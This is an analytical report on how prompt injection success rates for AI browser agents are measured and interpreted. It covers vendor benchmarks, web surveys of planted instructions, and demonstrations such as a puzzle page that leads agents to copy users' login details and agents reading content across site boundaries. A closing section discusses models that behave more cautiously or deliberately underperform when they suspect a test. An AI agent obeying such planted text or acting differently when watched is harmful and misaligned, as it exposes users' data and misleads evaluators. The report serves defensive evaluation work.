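| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | – |

These percentages must be averages of the estimated chance that an attack succeeds, probably calculated from many recorded attacks on each scenario. If they were the share of the 28 scenarios that were broken, the lowest possible figure above zero would be 3.6%, but Opus 5's is 2.0%.

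The relative gap between developers depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, the attack success rate was 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% for Opus 5, a ratio of about 15 to 1. With 15 attempts, the ratio was 10 to 1. Both ratios are uncertain because Opus 5's rates are so low.

Opus 5's attack success rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, although the model was the same. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks from newer competitions. The September runs also included switching to older models, but Anthropic found that this made little difference on this benchmark. For Fable 5.1, one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that switched and four in the 5,471 that didn't. The new attacks are therefore the more likely cause of the increase.

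Fable 5.1's very low rate is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 0.03% to 0.16%. Most of the remaining risk was in computer use, where the attack success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero for other tools.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 seem to conflict, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. Attacks succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that switched to an older model and 1.43% of those that didn't, so the pooled rate must lie between the two. But the published rate for one attempt is 0.6%. The figures could all be correct if the published rate gives every scenario equal weight and most successes came from scenarios with many attacks.

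Gray Swan tested Claude without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but it tested rival models through their public APIs, which may include safeguards that outsiders can't see or turn off. Any such safeguards would make the rival models look more robust than they are on their own, so they can't explain Claude's lead. But because they may exist, the benchmark can't cleanly compare the models alone. It also can't rank finished products, because a browser such as ChatGPT Atlas may have protections that the API lacks.

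The choice of attacks could favor any developer. In July, Anthropic warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was not comparable because competitors had attacked that model directly, and in September it left such models out. Choosing attacks that work on several models also excludes those that work only on Claude, which a determined attacker targeting Claude would look for.

Anthropic writes that all its models are substantially more robust than the others. The September results support this for Fable 5.1 but only weakly for Fable 5, which had an attack success rate of 6.5%, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A single fully vulnerable scenario out of 37 would add 2.7 percentage points, the same as the gap between them.

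### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

The US AI Safety Institute published attack success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, and WASP followed later that year. VentureBeat was therefore wrong to write, after Anthropic released the Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026, that nobody had quantified prompt injection until then. It also presented Anthropic as the one developer that publishes numbers.

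The narrower claim is that only Anthropic breaks down its results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. This breakdown is valuable because Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in a coding test and 78.6% in computer use. The prompt injection sections of Anthropic's July and September cards take all their rates for OpenAI, Google and Meta models from Gray Swan's tests rather than from those companies' own reports. This is weak evidence that comparable figures were still scarce, because Anthropic had little reason to advertise its rivals' results.

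OpenAI and Google do explain their methods. OpenAI's post on hardening Atlas describes how its automated attacker searches for weaknesses. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Parker's account of Chrome describes what each safeguard checks. These descriptions help outsiders judge whether a design is sensible, but not how often attacks succeed.

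A developer that publishes no attack success rates may still have a safer browser than one that publishes a detailed table. To find out which browser is safer, someone would have to attack Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome as finished products, on the same scenarios and with the same effort.

### Who gains from high and low rates

Developers choose which results to put first, and low attack success rates help them sell agents. In June, Anthropic called the Mythos models its most resilient to prompt injection so far, and Fable 5 its most robust model on general release. The browser results in the same card for Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, support neither claim. With the safeguards then in use, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 25 of the 129 scenarios, compared with five for Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 was behind, but someone who read only the introduction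 to the section would have drawn the wrong conclusion about browsers.

Anthropic has also published unfavorable results, including the 90.93% against Opus 5 and Gray Swan's thinking-mode error. It replaced a benchmark its models had almost perfect scores on with a harder one. A company interested only in low numbers would have done none of this. But even an honest developer can stop looking for attacks too early, because nothing prompts it to continue once the rate reaches zero.

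Companies that sell security tests or protective software have the opposite incentive, since alarming rates bring in customers. Seraphic, which sells browser security, promoted the 58% to 74% range from Cohen's simulated agent. Gray Swan sells attack testing, so it gains when its tools find weaknesses, but its customers include AI developers, who may prefer a tester that makes them look good.

These pressures do not cancel out, so averaging a developer's figure with a security company's would not give the true rate. Finding out who controlled each part of the test is more useful. Anthropic chose the attacks, safeguards and scoring in its browser tests. Gray Swan built and ran its own benchmark, but Anthropic chose which results to publish in its system cards.

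### Private test sets

Anthropic keeps its browser scenarios private and says its models never see them during training. If the scenarios were public, they could end up in a later model's training data, and a low attack success rate might then only show that the model had learned those attacks. Publishing them would also give working attacks to anyone targeting other agents. Anthropic also says that any fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it prefers to keep replacing its own.

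The main objection is that outsiders can't check the results. They can't judge whether the scenarios are realistic, how skilful the attacks are or whether the scoring program makes mistakes. They also can't tell whether the 110 scenarios used in September were new or a selection from the 129 used in July. If they were a selection, dropping 19 scenarios could have lowered the rates. Anthropic also reports checking by hand that every successful September browser attack was in a low-severity scenario, but readers can't assess that judgement.

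Tests by outside evaluators are also becoming harder to interpret. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires these evaluators to keep its classifiers for hacking and biology switched on. Gray Swan's results for Fable 5.1 therefore include answers from other models, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would require separating out the runs in which it answered.

One way to check a private test without publishing it is to pay outsiders to attack the model directly. A card that Anthropic published on June 30, 2026, included results from a bug bounty of this kind. In July, Anthropic was still setting up a bounty for Opus 5, and the September card reported no bounty for Fable 5.1.

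Developers could answer much of the criticism without releasing attack texts. They could publish the results for each scenario, as recommended earlier. They could let CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute rerun a random sample of the scenarios and publish its results. Once they retire a set of scenarios, they could release the websites and user tasks without the planted texts, so that other testers could write their own attacks and try them on several companies' browsers.

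## Relating test results to risk in use

To estimate harm to users, testers need to know, besides the attack success rate, how often agents meet hostile pages, how capable and persistent the attackers are, what a hijacked agent can reach, and how quickly someone notices and stops the attack.

Differences in exposure alone can change the answer enormously. The basic calculation is:

expected compromises = page visits × share of visits that are to hostile pages × success rate per hostile visit

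The table applies it to two invented illustrations, both with a per-attempt rate of 0.5%.

| | Illustration A: scattered hostile pages | Illustration B: one poisoned page |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits by agents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of visits to hostile pages | 1 in 100,000 | All |
| Visits to hostile pages | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected compromises | 0.05 | 5,000 |

From the same rate, a developer could correctly say that attackers hijack the agent once in 20 million visits (illustration A), and a critic could correctly say that one page can produce thousands of victims (illustration B).

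Illustration B assumes that the 0.5% applies to the text on that page, but a per-attempt rate is usually an average over many texts. If one text in 200 always works and the other 199 never do, the average is also 0.5%, yet a million agents reading one page will produce either a million compromises or none. An attacker who has practised in private will plant a text that works and reuse it, so the estimate of 5,000 compromises could be far too low.

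### Planted instructions on the public web

The rate of 1 in 100,000 in illustration A is close to what researchers have found, if "hostile" means any page that contains instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages collected in October 2025 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss such attacks. That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

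Few of these pages would do a user much harm. The table shows the instructions' aims. It also includes about 3,300 more instructions that the team found through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines. Some instructions have more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 3,358 |
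| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Override the task for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Website operators planted about 81% of the Common Crawl instructions on their own sites, often to interfere with programs that copy web content. Only 127 pages, about one in 9 million, had instructions in comments or other user posts, the kind of attack used in WASP and the kettle example. Instructions meant to steal data appeared on ten pages across all three sources, so at most one Common Crawl page in 120 million had them.

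Many agents would never read these instructions. About 87% were invisible to people, and more than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent that works from screenshots doesn't receive them.

Khodayari and colleagues also tried 100 of the instructions on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. They did so more often when they received only the page's text (3.9%) than when they received its HTML (1.1%), which often shows that a passage is hidden. The overall rate for closed-source models, such as GPT, was 0.6%.

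With one such page in 124,000 and a 0.6% success rate, a million visits to randomly chosen pages would produce about 0.05 successful attacks, the same as in illustration A. Most successful attacks would spoil a summary rather than steal a password. The test didn't let the models take actions, so it can't show how often a browser agent would have taken harmful ones.

The count of planted instructions is a lower bound. The search could miss text in images, text in other languages, unfamiliar phrasing, pages behind a login, and websites that show their instructions only to AI agents. A skilled attacker has good reason to use any of these. People also don't send agents to random pages. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but some kinds of site, including job listings and shops, had higher rates even among highly ranked sites.

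In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search of Common Crawl. Google used a program to pick out suspicious phrases, its Gemini model to assess whether they belonged to the surrounding text, and human reviewers to check the results. The search found pranks, requests for AI agents to stay away, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most looked like the work of individuals experimenting, and few used the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

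The number of pages in Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found more ambitious attempts, in which hidden text on websites was meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

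Success rates measured with professional attackers probably overstate the danger of the crude instructions these searches found, but they are a better guide to the danger from attackers such searches miss.

### What a hijacked agent can reach

The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Every agent that browses the open web has the second. If an agent isn't logged in to anything and holds no private files, obeying planted instructions can't reveal much, even if attacks often succeed. Other harms don't need all three capabilities, since an attacker can have an agent delete files without receiving any data.

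Risk in use also depends on the agent's settings. The attack success rates of 23.6% and 11.2% from Anthropic's 2025 pilot of its browser extension apply to an autonomous mode, in which Claude acts without asking. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic did not recommend this mode. By default, Claude asked the user before buying something, publishing or sharing personal data. Users could have stopped some of the successful attacks by saying no.

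### How long an attack lasts

Suppose 10,000 agents a day read a page whose planted text compromises 0.5% of them, or 50 a day. If the website's operator removes the text after two days, the total is 100 compromises. If the text stays up and keeps working at the same rate for eight months, the total is about 12,000.

Planted instructions can stay on a page for at least a year. Khodayari and colleagues looked in the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages they studied, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained a planted instruction. Most of these instructions came from the site's own operator, who has no reason to remove them, so a malicious review might disappear much sooner. Of the 4,608 instructions the team found in ordinary page elements, 1,583 were gone by January 2026.

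An agent's developer can also end an attack by making the agent resist it. Responses to two recent demonstrations suggest that this can take months or never happen.

### What demonstrations prove

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking. The user asks an agent to solve a puzzle on the attacker's page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, and its last step sends the agent to the user's private code repository to copy login details. LayerX tried this on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension, using a harmless file made for the test. All six copied the details and gave them to the attacker.

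LayerX's test proves that at least one attack worked on each of the six products. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because LayerX doesn't say how many attempts it made or how many failed. If LayerX tried each product once, the average success rate was at least 61%, with 95% confidence. If it kept revising the puzzle until it worked on each agent, the same six successes could have come from an attack that usually fails.

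The results may also have been out of date by June. LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic tried a fix that failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three never replied. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), the source for this account, includes no statement from any of the companies.

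In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington examined what a hijacked agent could do. In early 2026, they tested by hand whether the agents in seven browsers respect the same-origin policy. Since 1995, this rule has kept websites in a browser from reading each other's content, even when one is embedded in another, as an advertisement often is.

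ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read content embedded from other websites. For these four agents, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions. Claude for Chrome and Atlas could also read passwords masked as dots on screen. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't appear to receive embedded content, and they couldn't or wouldn't type into pages.

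Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that a hijacked agent could break the policy in four of the seven browsers, but they completed an attack only on Atlas. Neither number is an attack success rate. On Atlas, they got a page to steal content from another page embedded in it, and then got an embedded page to steal content from the page containing it. Simple planted instructions failed on the other three, and the study didn't aim to write better ones.

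The researchers called the responses from Google, Microsoft and Brave thoughtful. According to the University of Washington, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. OpenAI declined it because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The objection has some basis, because in the study's basic test of whether agents obey web pages, the user told the agent to do what the page said. But an attacker who wrote more effective text would not need the user's instruction, and the agent would have the same access to other websites' content.

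Other researchers can follow up a demonstration like this by measuring how often the failure occurs. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) introduces a benchmark of same-origin policy violations and finds that they are frequent in current agentic browsers. Its safeguard, SOPGuard, cut the violation rate to zero on that benchmark in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and added 2% to 6% to running time.

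### Changes after the test

Gemini in Chrome gained the ability to type into web pages while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were testing it. It could not do so in their early experiments, but it could after Google released an update in late January 2026. Someone relying on the earlier result after the update would have wrongly thought that a hijacked Gemini could not fill in an attacker's form.

Edge's Copilot agent could not act on pages in the University of Washington tests, but in August the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that compromised it and four other browser agents, as Callahan reports for Forkast. Some of the companies declined to fix the problem. Microsoft may have given Copilot new abilities since the earlier tests, or Zenity may have found a method that those tests missed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test websites, so anyone can check newer versions.

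A new tool can raise the risk even if the success rate stays the same. Suppose an agent can read a user's files but cannot send anything out. If an update lets it send email, an attacker who could previously only confuse the agent can now steal the files. An earlier test would still give the right rate for obeying planted text, but the consequences of obeying it would be much worse.

Attackers also change their methods. In the collection by Khodayari's team, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions. A filter that recognised those templates would stop most of these instructions today, but it would also give attackers a reason to write new templates. Google expects attacks to become more common and more skilful, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to lower their costs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating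 indirect prompt injections*, writes that developers cannot solve this problem once and then stop working on it.

Developers can keep an attack success rate current by repeating the test with attackers that adapt. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes several programs that search for working attacks. One has access only to the text that the AI system produces, as many real attackers would. Google uses the results to protect later versions.

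### Agents that suspect a test

An attack success rate measured on mock websites may not apply to real ones if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. The agent might notice an invented company name or an unusually empty inbox and become more careful than it would be with a real user's email.

Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 90% of runs, and obeys planted text in 0.1% of those runs and 2% of the rest. The measured rate is 0.29%. If real pages never made the agent suspicious, and it obeyed planted text on them 2% of the time, the true rate would be about seven times as high.

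The effect could also go the other way, because an agent that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in obeying a hostile page. BioShocking seems to work this way, since according to LayerX the agents treated stealing the login details as a move in a game.

There is little direct evidence on whether agents respond differently to planted instructions when they suspect a test. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) studies a different kind of misbehaviour, in which agents take steps that would help with almost any goal, such as avoiding oversight. It searched the written output of 1,680 runs for signs that the agent suspected a test. Most of the matches were ordinary uses of words like "evaluator". The clear cases usually came with a refusal or safe behaviour, but that doesn't prove suspicion caused the caution, because an especially suspicious-looking task could produce both. The search could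 not find every case, because some of the models' reasoning was encrypted and an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies models that deliberately do badly when they think they are being evaluated. It finds that this behaviour depends heavily on the prompt, and that an automated search for prompts can make it much stronger. It also suggests that even small changes in formatting or surrounding documents might shift a model's behaviour, which would make a test result hard to apply elsewhere.

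In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Alignment evaluations test the model's own conduct, not its response to hostile web pages, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's prompt injection rates are too low.

Testers could measure how signs of a test affect the agent by planting the same texts on two sets of pages, one with obvious signs of a test and one copied closely from real browsing. If the agent obeys the texts more often on the realistic pages, the attack success rate on the artificial pages is too low. Testers could more easily compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but this is less reliable because cruder attacks may make the agent more suspicious.

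### The dispute over rates

Some security researchers think that low attack success rates are falsely reassuring, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. When Anthropic announced that its safeguards had cut the rate to 11.2%, Willison replied that he could hardly imagine releasing such an agent being a good idea without completely reliable protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that a model's behaviour varies too much to offer the guarantees that a browser's design can, and they recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

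Anthropic says it publishes its rates to show progress and does not claim to have solved the problem. Progress would be very hard to see without rates, because a single successful demonstration looks the same whether an agent obeys half of all planted texts or one in 10,000. In illustration B, cutting the rate from 0.5% to 0.005% would reduce the expected number of victims from 5,000 to 50, even though the attacker would still succeed.

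The objection has more force when the attacker wants one particular target, such as a company's files. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once if the success rate per attempt is 0.5%, but would have about a 5% chance if it is 0.005%, so a lower rate still helps. But if the attacker can practise on a private copy until one text works reliably, an average that includes all the failed texts is a poor guide to whether the attempt that reaches the company will succeed.

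A company in that position would be safer relying on limits on what the agent can access, since those can hold even when the agent obeys the attacker. Developers can still build these limits badly, and the way to find out is to attack the agent repeatedly and count how often the limits fail.
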